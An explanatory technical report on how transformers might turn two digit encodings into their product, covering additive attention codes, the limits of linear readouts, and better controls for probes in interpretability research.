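# How transformers turn an encoding of two digits into their product

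## Background: multiplication inside a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, or single digits) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A reader can follow a multiplication line by line if the model writes out its working, but if it gives the answer directly, any intermediate quantities exist only as patterns of numbers inside the network. The simplest of these quantities is the product of two single digits. For example, a network that represents the digits 7 and 8 internally has to produce 56, or something that serves the same purpose.

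Researchers usually study how transformers multiply by training small models only on multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. A model trained in the ordinary way, on questions and answers, got fewer than 1% of products right. The same architecture reached 100% with implicit chain of thought, a training method that starts with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them until the model answers directly. A network of this size can therefore multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps.

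### The parts of a transformer

The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention comes first and moves information between positions. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, follows and works on one position at a time. If h is the residual stream at some position when the layer begins, then

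h′ = h + attention output
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress what follows from this: the residual stream is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. If layer 1 writes a code for the digit 7, that code is still in the sum at layer 2 unless something subtracts it.

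An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream x_j at every position it can see by a matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results, and multiplies that average by a second matrix W_O:

head output = W_O (A_1 W_V x_1 + A_2 W_V x_2 + …)

The attention weights A_j are positive numbers that add up to 1. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it can attend to. If a head puts half its weight on the token 7 and half on the token 8, its output is half the vector for 7 plus half the vector for 8. The vector for 7 is the same whether the other digit is an 8 or a 2.

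When its attention weights are fixed, a head is a linear operation on the vectors it fetches. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. If the transformer has no MLPs, the final scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

An attention head's attention weights depend on the input, so a head whose weights change with the digits is not linear overall. Transformers also apply layer normalisation before each part of a layer reads the stream. This subtracts the vector's average, which is a linear step, and then divides by the vector's spread. The division multiplies the whole vector by one number that varies with the input, so it is strictly non-linear. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed parts of layer normalisation into neighbouring weights and treat the remaining factor as a rescaling.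 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

The MLP is a different sort of object. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the usual decomposition into neurons, each with an input vector K_i and an output vector V_i:

MLP(x) = σ(x·K_1) V_1 + σ(x·K_2) V_2 + …

Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input vector, applies a fixed non-linear function σ, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. The simplest common choice of σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

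The bend in σ lets the effect of changing one digit depend on the other. Suppose the input to a ReLU neuron, including a constant term, is a + b − 10, where a and b are two digits. For 3 and 4 the activation is 0, and raising the 3 to a 4 leaves it at 0. For 7 and 8 the activation is 5, and raising the 7 to an 8 makes it 6. Multiplication needs this kind of dependence because adding 1 to a digit raises the product by 8 if the other digit is 8, but by only 2 if the other digit is 2. An MLP can provide it, but attention with frozen weights cannot. MLPs are also harder to study than attention. Elhage and colleagues could not extend their linear analysis to MLPs, and they call this lack of progress a major weakness of their work.

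After the last layer, the unembedding matrix applies a linear map that converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for every possible next token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it, so everything that determines an output digit must reach that earlier position by the final layer.

### Long multiplication in columns

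Bai and colleagues number the digits of each operand from the right, so that a_0 is the units digit of the first number and b_0 that of the second. A digit product a_i b_j belongs to column k = i + j, and the school method then runs as follows:

s_k = sum of a_i b_j over all i + j = k
ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1)
c_k = ĉ_k mod 10
r_k = ĉ_k ÷ 10, rounded down

Here s_k is the column sum, r_k the carry that leaves the column (with r_(−1) = 0), ĉ_k the column total, and c_k the digit that appears in the answer. Some papers call ĉ_k the running sum. For 38 × 47 the digits are a_1 = 3, a_0 = 8, b_1 = 4 and b_0 = 7:

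| Column k | Digit products | Column sum s_k | Carry in r_(k−1) | Column total ĉ_k | Output digit c_k | Carry out r_k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8×7 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 8×4 + 3×7 | 53 | 5 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 3×4 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output digits, from the bottom row up, give 1786.

Only the 6 of 56 appears in this answer. The 5 is carried into the next column, where it raises the total from 53 to 58. The column total is the convenient quantity to look for inside a network because it determines both the output digit and the carry, but it is easy to confuse with a digit product. In column 0 the two are equal, so a researcher who finds 56 there can't tell which one the network represents. In column 1 the network must account for the effect of 53, but the arithmetic doesn't require it to represent 32 and 21 separately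 along the way.

Four-digit problems have sixteen digit products, four of them in column 3. For 9999 × 9999, those four products sum to 324, and an incoming carry of 26 brings the column's total to 350. The order in which a model writes the answer's digits also matters. The models of Bai and colleagues write the lowest digit first, so the early columns are already written when the model reaches the later ones. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, train models that write the highest digit first, so a carry must be computed before the model has written any of the lower digits as tokens.

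### Probes, patching and ablation

A linear probe is a linear function that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors to predict a known quantity. To look for the column total, they run the model on many multiplications, save the vector at one layer and position each time, fit the function on some of the problems and test it on the rest. Success means that a linear function can read the quantity from the vector. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use the quantity, and that the probe may have picked up on something that merely correlates with it. Among other safeguards, they recommend a control task in which the same kind of probe has to learn random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real quantity is weak evidence that the vector encodes the quantity.

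A non-linear probe trained to predict a product could take a vector that encodes 7 and 8 and do the multiplication itself, so its success would not show that the network had computed the product. This is a good reason to use linear probes here, although a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent.

In activation patching, researchers replace an internal vector with the one the model produced on another input, let the computation continue, and see how the output changes. In the earlier example, 38 × 47, the replacement could come from a run on 81 × 56 = 4536. Both problems have a column sum of 53 in column 1, but the carry into that column is 5 for 38 × 47 and 0 for 81 × 56. If replacing one vector changes the tens digit from 8 to 3, that vector controls the carry's effect on the answer.

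Satariyan and colleagues ran this kind of test on four-digit problems. They paired each problem that had a carry of 10 into column 3 with a donor problem whose carry was 5 and whose column sum was as close as possible to the original's. They then replaced only the vector at the position that predicts the column-3 digit with the donor's. When they patched after the third of the model's six layers, the digit changed to the value that the donor's carry would give in 46% of cases. This rose to 67% after the fourth layer and 84% after the fifth.

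Satariyan and colleagues point out that the matching leaves an ambiguity. In the two-digit example, a vector holding the carry 0 and one holding the finished column total 53 both lead to a 3. A donor with a different column sum would distinguish the two. For example, 21 × 82 has a column sum of 12 and again a carry of 0, so a vector holding the carry should give 3 (from 53 + 0) and one holding the total should give 2. They also say that patching "locates where the carry is held, not how it is computed".

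Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average. If performance drops, the component was necessary. If researchers ablate everything else and the behaviour survives, the component is sufficient. If ablating a component has no effect, it may still be involved, because a second component may do the same job. *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that patching results depend on the choice of replacement input and of the output to measure, and that a site can matter even if its weights don't compute the result. For example, a vector can be crucial simply because it carries the product 56 from an earlier component.

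### Where a result appears, how it is represented, how it is computed

These methods support different claims, and papers on arithmetic do not always keep them apart.

We can locate a result such as 56 by finding the first layer and position at which it is readable, or at which patching changes it. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) gives a clear example from addition modulo 59, in which sums wrap round to 0 after 58. Linear probes for the model's answer failed just before the last MLP and succeeded just after it. When the researchers ran only the relevant attention matrices, that MLP and the unembedding, they got the right answer for 99.94% of all number pairs. Together, these results are strong evidence that the last MLP does the addition.

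The network can represent the product in different forms. It might store 56 as a distance along a single direction, as a direction used for no other product, as a separate 5 and 6, or as Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the number at chosen periods. The form limits what the next layer can easily do with the product.

Explaining how a transformer computes a product requires identifying the operation that produced it and the inputs to that operation. An MLP that outputs 56 might hold what amounts to a table of a hundred digit pairs, or it might apply something closer to a formula. We can't tell which from where the 56 appears or how the model represents it.

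Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how inferring the third claim from the first two can go wrong. They trained transformers to report the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. (In base 16, the number 255 has the digit 15 at positions 0 and 1.) The textbook formula is N/B^D, rounded down, modulo B, which suggests a computation in stages. Probe results seemed to confirm the stages. At the position of the token for D, a linear probe recovered B^D perfectly and the quotient N/B^D almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is exact prediction.

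Darade and Thorat then patched what the answer positions fetch from that token. When the donor problem differed only in N or only in B, the model kept its original answer every time. When the donor differed only in D, the model switched to the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. A quotient depends on all three numbers, so the answer positions were fetching D from that token, not the quotient. The same quantities were also substantially readable in untrained networks with random weights. The patching covers one route through one kind of model, but it shows that an intermediate can be perfectly readable without being used.

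In this report, a joint encoding is any internal vector from which both operands can be recovered, and the readout is the step in which later layers turn that vector into a result. Bai and colleagues say they "partially reverse-engineer" their model, and they trace the part before the readout in some detail. Attention heads in the first layer attend to pairs of digits and store information about each pair at earlier token positions, called cache sites, where the second layer can retrieve it. They describe the contents of these sites as pairwise products. By their own formula, however, each head adds a vector for one digit to a vector for the other, and this sum records which two digits are present but is not yet their product. The formula therefore doesn't explain how the model gets from a vector that encodes 7 and 8 to 56 or, if it never forms 56 as a separate quantity, how it produces the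 6 in the answer and the 5 carried to the next column.

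## What attention writes when it reads two digits

Bai and colleagues chose four-digit problems because they are the simplest on which ordinary training fails and implicit chain of thought works. The smallest network in which implicit chain of thought works has two layers with four attention heads each. They trained this network from scratch on 80,800 problems, about one in a thousand of the 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. They kept 1,000 more problems for validation and 1,000 for testing. The model got every test problem right, so it can't simply be recalling memorised answers.

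### The steps that training removed

The written steps in the training text were the rows of long multiplication. For 8331 × 5015 they look like this, in ordinary digit order (the model sees every number with its lowest digit first):

| Row | Result | Total of the rows so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8331 × 5 | 41,655 | – |
| 8331 × 10 | 83,310 | 124,965 |
| 8331 × 0 | 0 | 124,965 |
| 8331 × 5000 | 41,655,000 | 41,779,965 (the answer) |

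Only the results and totals appear in the text. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the left end, so the first row disappeared first. Once 41,655 is gone, the model still has to write the total 124,965, which it can do reliably only if it accounts for the missing row internally.

Each row multiplies one whole operand by one digit of the other, with the carries already added. The hundreds digit of 41,655 is 6 because 5 × 3 = 15 and a carry of 1 comes in from the right. Neither the 15 nor any column total ĉ_k appears in the text. If the trained network does form single-digit products, it did not copy them from the steps it was trained on.

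The comparison model, trained on the same problems without the steps, got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. Training for 60 epochs instead of 13 made no difference, and a network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. Both models learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit quickly, then c_2, but never learned c_3 to c_6. These middle digits are hard to compute. For example, c_3 depends on ten digit products, four in its own column and six that can affect the carry.

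Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change to the weights improves, where the model never connects the middle digits to all the operand digits they depend on. The two-layer network can represent a good solution, since it also reached 99% without written steps when they added a training loss for predicting the column total. I would be more cautious about their statement that scaling doesn't help, because in the same passage they cite a 2023 result by Yang and colleagues in which a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model levelled off at 95%, far above 1%.

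*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing numbers as a one-dimensional sequence, and reports that a network with 321 parameters can multiply by working locally on a two-dimensional outer product of the operands. But an outer product is the grid of all products a_i b_j, so that network is given the digit products as input. Its success suggests that adding columns and passing carries can be easy with the right layout, but does not explain how a transformer gets from two digits to their product.

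### Large models without tools

The best models of 2026 can multiply four-digit numbers. Bai and colleagues write that models such as Llama-3.2 90B and GPT-4 fail at this, which was a fair description of models from 2023 and 2024. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested thirteen models on 1,000 four-digit problems, with ten solved examples in the prompt and an instruction to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and Kimi K2.5 92.0%. Others did worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 71.8% and GPT-5.2 at 33.2%.

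These figures are rough. The researchers couldn't force GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.2 to begin with the answer, so they discarded responses that contained written working, which may have left them with easier problems. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% when they ran it on their own machines instead of through an outside service, and zero when they left out the solved examples. Even 90.6% is far from failure, whereas Baherwani and colleagues claimed that the frontier models of the time couldn't do five-digit multiplication without writing out their reasoning.

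Errors also turn up on much smaller problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 answered correctly whenever both operands were at most 126, but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small open models on three-digit problems and reported scores of 26.5% for Qwen3.5-2B and 2.6% for Gemma-4-E2B. These scores don't show how a model multiplies, but researchers can follow most of the two-layer network's attention by eye.

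### The attention tree

Bai and colleagues illustrate the network's attention with the output digit c_2. To compute this digit, the school method needs the products a_2 b_0, a_1 b_1 and a_0 b_2 from column 2, and the carry from column 1, which depends on a_1 b_0, a_0 b_1 and a_0 b_0. The model predicts c_2 at the position of c_1, the last token written so far.

In the second layer, heads 3 and 4 attend from there to six earlier positions: b_0, b_2, b_3, a delimiter between question and answer, c_0 and c_1 itself. Several of these are cache sites, where first-layer heads have already attended to pairs of digits:

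| Cache site | Digits that first-layer heads read there | Column of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b_0 | a_2 and b_0 | 2 |
| b_2 | a_1 and b_1; a_0 and b_2 | 2 |
| b_3 | a_0 and b_1 | 1 |
| c_0 | a_1 and b_0; a_0 and b_1 | 1 |

Bai and colleagues call this pattern an attention tree, because the position that predicts c_2 branches to cache sites and each cache site branches to digits. They find similar trees for the other output digits.

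The table is missing the pair a_0 b_0. Bai and colleagues aren't sure how this product reaches c_2. The model might reuse information about a_0 and b_0 that it fetched for other pairs, or a second-layer head might pick up a_0 through a small amount of direct attention. They note that the product matters relatively little for c_2.

The tree comes from attention maps averaged over 1,000 held-out problems. To check that the relevant digits affect the answer, the researchers also replaced one operand digit at a time and measured the change in the logits of each output digit. In the successful model, the output digits responded to the operand digits they should depend on, whereas in the ordinary model some of these connections to the middle digits were missing. This is good evidence that the information reaches the output digits, but weaker evidence that it follows the route shown in the tree,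 because changing an input digit changes every vector that depends on it. Patching only the vector at b_2 would test that cache site directly, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

### Adding two digit vectors

Consider a first-layer head that puts a share α of its attention on digit a and the remaining 1 − α on digit b. If E[n] is the embedding of digit n, the head's output is

W_O (α W_V E[a] + (1 − α) W_V E[b])
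= α W_O W_V E[a] + (1 − α) W_O W_V E[b]

Bai and colleagues write A_i for W_O W_V E[a_i] and B_j for W_O W_V E[b_j], which gives

head output = αA_i + (1 − α)B_j + ε

Here ε is the head's input from other tokens. The formula leaves out position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. With fixed attention weights, these shift the output by the same amount for every choice of digits. Layer normalisation doesn't mix the two digits at this stage, because each operand position still holds only its own digit at the input to the first layer.

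Both digits pass through the same matrices, so apart from position effects, a 7 produces the same vector whether it is the first operand or the second. If v(n) is the vector for digit n, the output for digits a and b is αv(a) + (1 − α)v(b), where α is the attention weight on a.

The possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, which is the set of points obtained by adding every point in one set to every point in another. For a small example, suppose that the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, with v(0) = (0, 0), v(1) = (4, 0) and v(2) = (0, 4), and that α = 3/4. The digit a then contributes (0, 0), (3, 0) or (0, 3), and b contributes (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Their sums are:

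| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| a = 1 | (3, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |
| a = 2 | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Each row of the table forms a small triangle. The three triangles sit at the corners of a larger one with the same shape and three times the size.

Bai and colleagues see this kind of nesting in the real model when they plot head outputs with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The points form clusters, one for each value of one digit, and the points inside each cluster repeat the overall arrangement. They explain this through the covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. For independently chosen digits, and ignoring ε,

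Σ_output = α²Σ_A + (1 − α)²Σ_B

Fixing a removes the first term and leaves (1 − α)²Σ_B, the spread within one cluster. Both digits use the same matrices, so Σ_A and Σ_B are equal if all digits are equally common in both places. The cluster centers and the points within each cluster then vary along the same directions, but at different scales. In the small example, a contributes nine times as much variance as b.

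### Why the sum is not a product

The nested clusters are evidence that these heads don't multiply the digits. If a head's output held only the product, the clusters would have different sizes, because changing b affects the product more when a is large. The cluster for a = 0 would be a single point, since changing b would have no effect. Adding vectors instead gives every cluster the same size and shape. In the small example, the three pairs with a = 0 all have the product 0, yet they occupy three different points.

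The formula for the head output describes an additive code, a weighted sum of one vector for each digit. A product has an interaction term, a part that we can't write as a function of one digit plus a function of the other, and the formula has none. The paper's abstract suggests otherwise when it describes the heads as implementing partial products "by forming Minkowski sums between pairs of digits".

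A more charitable reading is that "partial product" is shorthand for the pair of digits from which the model can derive the product. That fits both the attention maps and the claim to have only partially reverse-engineered the model. On this reading, the cache sites hold the digits to be multiplied after first-layer attention.

There is some room for a product term that the formula misses. The plots show only three dimensions, and Bai and colleagues don't report how large ε is. The attention weight α might also vary with the digits. If the head attends only to a and b, with attention scores s_a and s_b, the softmax gives

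α = 1 / (1 + e^(s_b − s_a))

If the scores depend only on position, α stays fixed and the output is additive. If they also depend on the digits, the weight on v(a) can change with b, which creates an interaction. Averaging α over 1,000 problems can hide this, because a head with an average α of 1/2 might have an α of 1/4 on some problems and 3/4 on others.

### How the attention weight affects the code

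With α fixed at 1/2, the head output no longer shows which digit came from which operand. In the small example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give (2, 2). With all ten digits, the 100 ordered pairs produce at most 55 different outputs. This loss is harmless for multiplication because 7 × 8 equals 8 × 7, and swapping the two digits leaves their product in the same column.

Other collisions would make the product unrecoverable from the output. If the digit vectors were equally spaced along a line, an equal-weight sum would give the same output for 3 and 4 as for 2 and 5, although the products are 12 and 10. Both α and the arrangement of the digit vectors therefore affect whether the output is a joint encoding, from which later layers can recover both digits.

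With unequal weights, the order of the digits can survive, but one digit counts for more than the other. Suppose a later layer reads the output through a linear function that assigns the value f(n) to v(n). Leaving out constants and ε, it obtains

αf(a) + (1 − α)f(b)

The same f applies to both digits because the same matrices process both. At α = 3/4, the first digit has three times the weight of the second. Swapping the digits changes the result by (2α − 1)(f(a) − f(b)). Unless α is 1/2, a linear readout of this one head can therefore give the same result for both orders only if f gives every digit the same value. A second head that gives more weight to the other digit could make the combined result the same for both orders, but that result would still be a function of a plus a function of b.

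## What can be read linearly from two added digit codes

An MLP neuron, the unembedding matrix and a linear probe all start with a weighted sum of a vector's entries. On an additive code, whether one head or several wrote it, this sum has the form f(a) + g(b). So to find what a linear readout can recover from such a code, we can ask which functions of two digits have this form. In the calculations below, a and b run from 0 to 9, and all 100 ordered pairs are equally common.

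### The product as a number

The product does not have this form. To see why, take any function F(a, b) and compute its second difference:

F(a+1, b+1) − F(a+1, b) − F(a, b+1) + F(a, b)

If F(a, b) = f(a) + g(b), then F(a + 1, b + 1) − F(a + 1, b) − F(a, b + 1) + F(a, b) is 0, because every f and g term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If F(a, b) = ab, the same expression is always 1. For 7 and 8 it is 72 − 64 − 63 + 56 = 1. A linear readout of an additive code has the form f(a) + g(b), so it must get at least one of these four products wrong.

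The errors grow when the digits are further apart. For the four pairs made of 0 and 9, the same calculation gives 81 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 81, so every additive readout misses at least one of those products by 20.25 or more.

On average, though, an additive readout comes fairly close. Multiplying out (a − 4.5)(b − 4.5) and rearranging gives

ab = (4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25) + (a − 4.5)(b − 4.5)

The first bracket is additive and the last term is the interaction term. The interaction term averages to zero over b for any fixed a, and over a for any fixed b. It is therefore uncorrelated with every function of one digit alone, and no other choice of f and g gives a smaller squared error.

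The variance of a digit is 8.25, so the interaction term has variance 8.25² = 68.0625. The product has variance 402.1875, and the additive part accounts for the remaining 334.125, or 83%. Using the additive part to predict the product gives a mean absolute error of 6.25. No additive function has a smaller mean absolute error, because the interaction term is positive for exactly half the pairs in every row and column of the multiplication table.

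The best additive fit gives 47.25 for 7 × 8 instead of 56, and −20.25 for 0 × 0. Rounded to the nearest whole number, it is right for only four of the 100 pairs: 4 × 4, 4 × 5, 5 × 4 and 5 × 5. A linear probe for the product can still reach an R² of 0.83 on a vector that contains only the sum of the two digit codes. That score alone is therefore weak evidence that the network has multiplied the digits.

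### The product as a single token

For non-zero digits, the logarithm of the product is the sum of the digits' logarithms, log ab = log a + log b, so a linear probe for it could reach a perfect R² on an additive code.

A network can also use the logarithm to choose the right product from a list. Suppose the vocabulary has one token for each of the 37 different products of two digits. Let t = log a + log b and L_c = log c, and give the token for c the logit

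z_c = 2tL_c − L_c²

This logit is linear in t, and so linear in the code. It also equals t² − (t − L_c)². Since t² is the same for every token, the largest logit belongs to the token whose logarithm is closest to t, and that token is the correct product. For 7 × 8, t is 4.0254, and the logits for 54, 56 and 63 are 16.2021, 16.2035 and 16.1896.

Zero has no logarithm, but any sufficiently low number can stand in for log 0. If we use −10 for both the digit 0 and the token 0, t is at most −7.8 when a digit is zero and at least 0 otherwise. The readout then picks the token 0 exactly when a digit is zero, and it is right for all 100 pairs.

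No single weighted sum of the code equals the product for every pair of digits, but weighted sums used as logits can still give the correct token the highest score, such as 56 for 7 × 8. Comparing the logits to find the highest is a non-linear step, and no other non-linear step is required in this case.

The readout has to be precise because the logarithms of the two closest products, 63 and 64, differ by only 0.016. An error of 0.8% in the implied product can change the answer from one to the other. Their logits are also so close that the network would have to multiply all its logits by about 10,000 to give 63 odds of twelve to one over 64.

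Single-token answers are common in real models. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, found 3,023 products of numbers from 0 to 99 that are single tokens in all three language models they studied. The two-layer network of Bai and colleagues writes one digit at a time, so it can't use this shortcut. Logarithms don't help it add up a column either, because two pairs of numbers can have the same sum of logarithms but different sums. For example, the digit products 32 and 21 multiply to 672, as do 56 and 12, but the first pair adds up to 53 and the second to 68.

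The same calculation gives reason for caution about probes that treat each product as a separate class. A logistic probe, which gives each class a linear score and picks the highest, could identify all 37 products perfectly from an additive code. In practice, results can change greatly depending on whether a probe predicts a single number or chooses among classes. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to read the first digit of a three-digit sum from the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B. Logistic probes reached about 92% in the last layers, while linear regression, rounded to the nearest digit, did poorly in every layer.

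### The last digit and the tens digit

A network that writes the lowest digit first has to produce the 6 of 56, and a linear readout of an additive code cannot do this for all pairs. Let D(a, b) be the logit for the digit 1 minus the logit for the digit 9. Both logits are additive, so D is too, and therefore

D(1, 1) + D(9, 9) = D(1, 9) + D(9, 1)

The products 1 × 1 = 1 and 9 × 9 = 81 end in 1, so both terms on the left must be positive. The products 1 × 9 and 9 × 1 end in 9, so both terms on the right must be negative. The two sides can't be equal, so at least one of the four last digits must be wrong or tied. The digits 2 and 8 lead to the same contradiction, since 4 and 64 end in 4 while 16 ends in 6.

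The tens digit is different, because it depends only on the size of the product. If we write products below 10 with a leading zero, the tens digit is at least k exactly when ab is at least 10k. Let θ_k = log(10k − 0.5), and give the tens digit k the logit

kt − (θ_1 + … + θ_k)

Going from k − 1 to k changes this logit by t − θ_k, which is positive exactly when ab is at least 10k. For 56, the logits rise until k = 5 and then fall, so 5 has the highest logit. A linear readout of an additive code can therefore choose the 5 that is carried into the next column, but the units digit, 6, requires a non-linear step before the logits. Whether the network needs this step depends on the form its answer must take.

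Older language models showed a similar contrast on longer multiplications. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) found that, for products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B assigned an average probability of 0.86 to the correct first digit and 0.13 to the correct last digit. They think the model likely rounds the operands, for example treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400, which is enough to find the leading 2.

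A transformer with MLPs is not restricted to linear readouts, so the additive limit does not explain this. The last digit depends on only two operand digits, with 100 possible combinations, so a model can easily learn to get it right in training. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports that after fine-tuning on multiplication, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B got both the first and the last digits right more than 95% of the time, while accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%.

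### What the digit vectors must provide

The two impossibility proofs hold for any additive code, but the readouts that succeed also need suitable digit vectors. The best numerical fit requires a linear function that maps the vector v(n) to n, and the token readout requires one that maps it to log n. If no digit vector is a combination of the other nine with weights that add up to 1, a linear readout (with a constant) can assign any ten values to the ten digits. This condition requires at least nine dimensions.

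It is unclear how fully real head outputs meet this condition. Bai and colleagues reconstructed their network's digit embeddings from six Fourier features with a median R² of 0.84, so some of the variation lies outside those features. Adding the remaining frequencies made the fit perfect, but ten independent functions can fit any ten numbers perfectly. The embeddings may well allow every f, but a head passes on only part of each embedding, and noise can obscure a function that depends on a small component. The logarithm readout would be affected first because its tolerance is only 0.8%.

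The successful readouts also need equal weights on the two digits, which requires either α = 1/2 or a second head with the weights swapped. With a single head at α = 3/4, the best possible R² for the product is 0.66 instead of 0.83. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, doubled to add up to 2, the logarithm readout gives 8 for 2 × 8 and 32 for 8 × 2.

Layer normalisation complicates this slightly. Its division does not change the order of the logits by itself, but many models add a learned constant vector afterwards. The size of the divisor then affects how the logits compare. Because the divisor depends on both digits together, it could in principle introduce a small interaction between them.

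### How to control a probe for multiplication

The standard control for probes, a task with random labels, instead measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and by this measure the linear probe is far better, at 26.0 points against 4.5.

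For digit products, the equivalent control would assign a random number to each of the 100 digit pairs. A linear probe on an additive code has at most 18 free parameters besides the constant, so it explains on average 18/99, or 18%, of the variance of the random numbers it was fitted to. It can explain 83% of the variance of the product, which gives a selectivity of 65 points even though nothing in the vector has been multiplied. The control fails here because random labels remove the product's relationship to each digit separately, as well as the interaction between the digits.

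Shuffling the real products has the same weakness. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts control tasks to numerical targets by shuffling them, and measures how much lower the probe's error is on the real targets than on the shuffled ones. An additive code could still score well on this measure.

Random labels can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. If a network had a separate direction for each of the 100 digit pairs, a linear probe could read both the products and the random labels perfectly. The probe's selectivity would then be zero, even though far more can be read linearly from the vector than from an additive code.

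A better control preserves what each digit predicts separately and tests only what is left. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a similar control for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain of thought, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. In a multiplication experiment, the two digits are the known predictors to hold fixed.

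*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what a model's vector adds to a baseline by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the vector, then subtracting the first score from the second. For digit products, a suitable baseline is a list of twenty entries, ten that mark the value of a and ten that mark the value of b. A linear probe on this list is exactly an additive function with a free value for each digit. It reaches an R² of 0.83, and any reliable gain from adding the model's vector must come from an interaction between the digits.

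An equivalent test subtracts the additive fit from the product and uses the remainder, (a − 4.5)(b − 4.5), as the target. The probe should still receive the two digits as extra inputs, as three simple cases show:

| Content of the vector | R² for the product | R² for the interaction term | R² for the interaction term, with both digits supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive code | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
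| Interaction term only | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| Product only | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |

An ordinary linear probe for the product scores much higher on the additive code than on the interaction term, even though only the interaction term requires multiplication. Probing for the interaction term instead corrects this ranking, but it barely detects a vector that holds the finished product. The probe would have to subtract the additive part from the product, and the vector doesn't include the digits needed to calculate that part. The last column distinguishes the additive code from both the interaction term and the finished product.

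Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a scale for such scores. It places a probe's R² between a floor, which simple inputs can already reach, and a ceiling, which the full input allows:

share of the gap recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best additive prediction from both digits has an R² of 0.83 for the product. With this as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, an R² of 0.95 covers about 70% of the gap. Garg defines the floor by the information in a restricted set of inputs, but the two digits together determine the product, so that definition would put the floor at 1. We therefore restrict the kind of function used for the prediction.

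Garg's reanalysis of a model trained on the board game Othello shows how much the choice of baseline can matter when judging a probe. A linear probe identified each square as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, which was better than chance (46%) but worse than a baseline that used who had placed each disc and ignored later flips (80%). When the probe instead classified squares as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, it scored 99%, against 81% for the corresponding baseline, so the vectors did reflect the flips.

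The baseline should allow a free value for each digit. In their study of digit extraction, Darade and Thorat regressed the intermediate quantities on the raw numbers N, B and D and got an R² between 0.25 and 0.50, far below their probes' scores. Their baseline allows only a straight-line effect of each input. That restriction doesn't matter for a digit product, because the best additive fit is a straight line in each digit, but it would make the baseline too low for last digits or logarithms.

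The researcher should also test the probe on digit pairs left out of its training data. If all 100 pairs appear in training and the vector has a separate direction for each, a linear probe can learn a separate value for each pair. Success on new pairs is better evidence that the vector represents the product.

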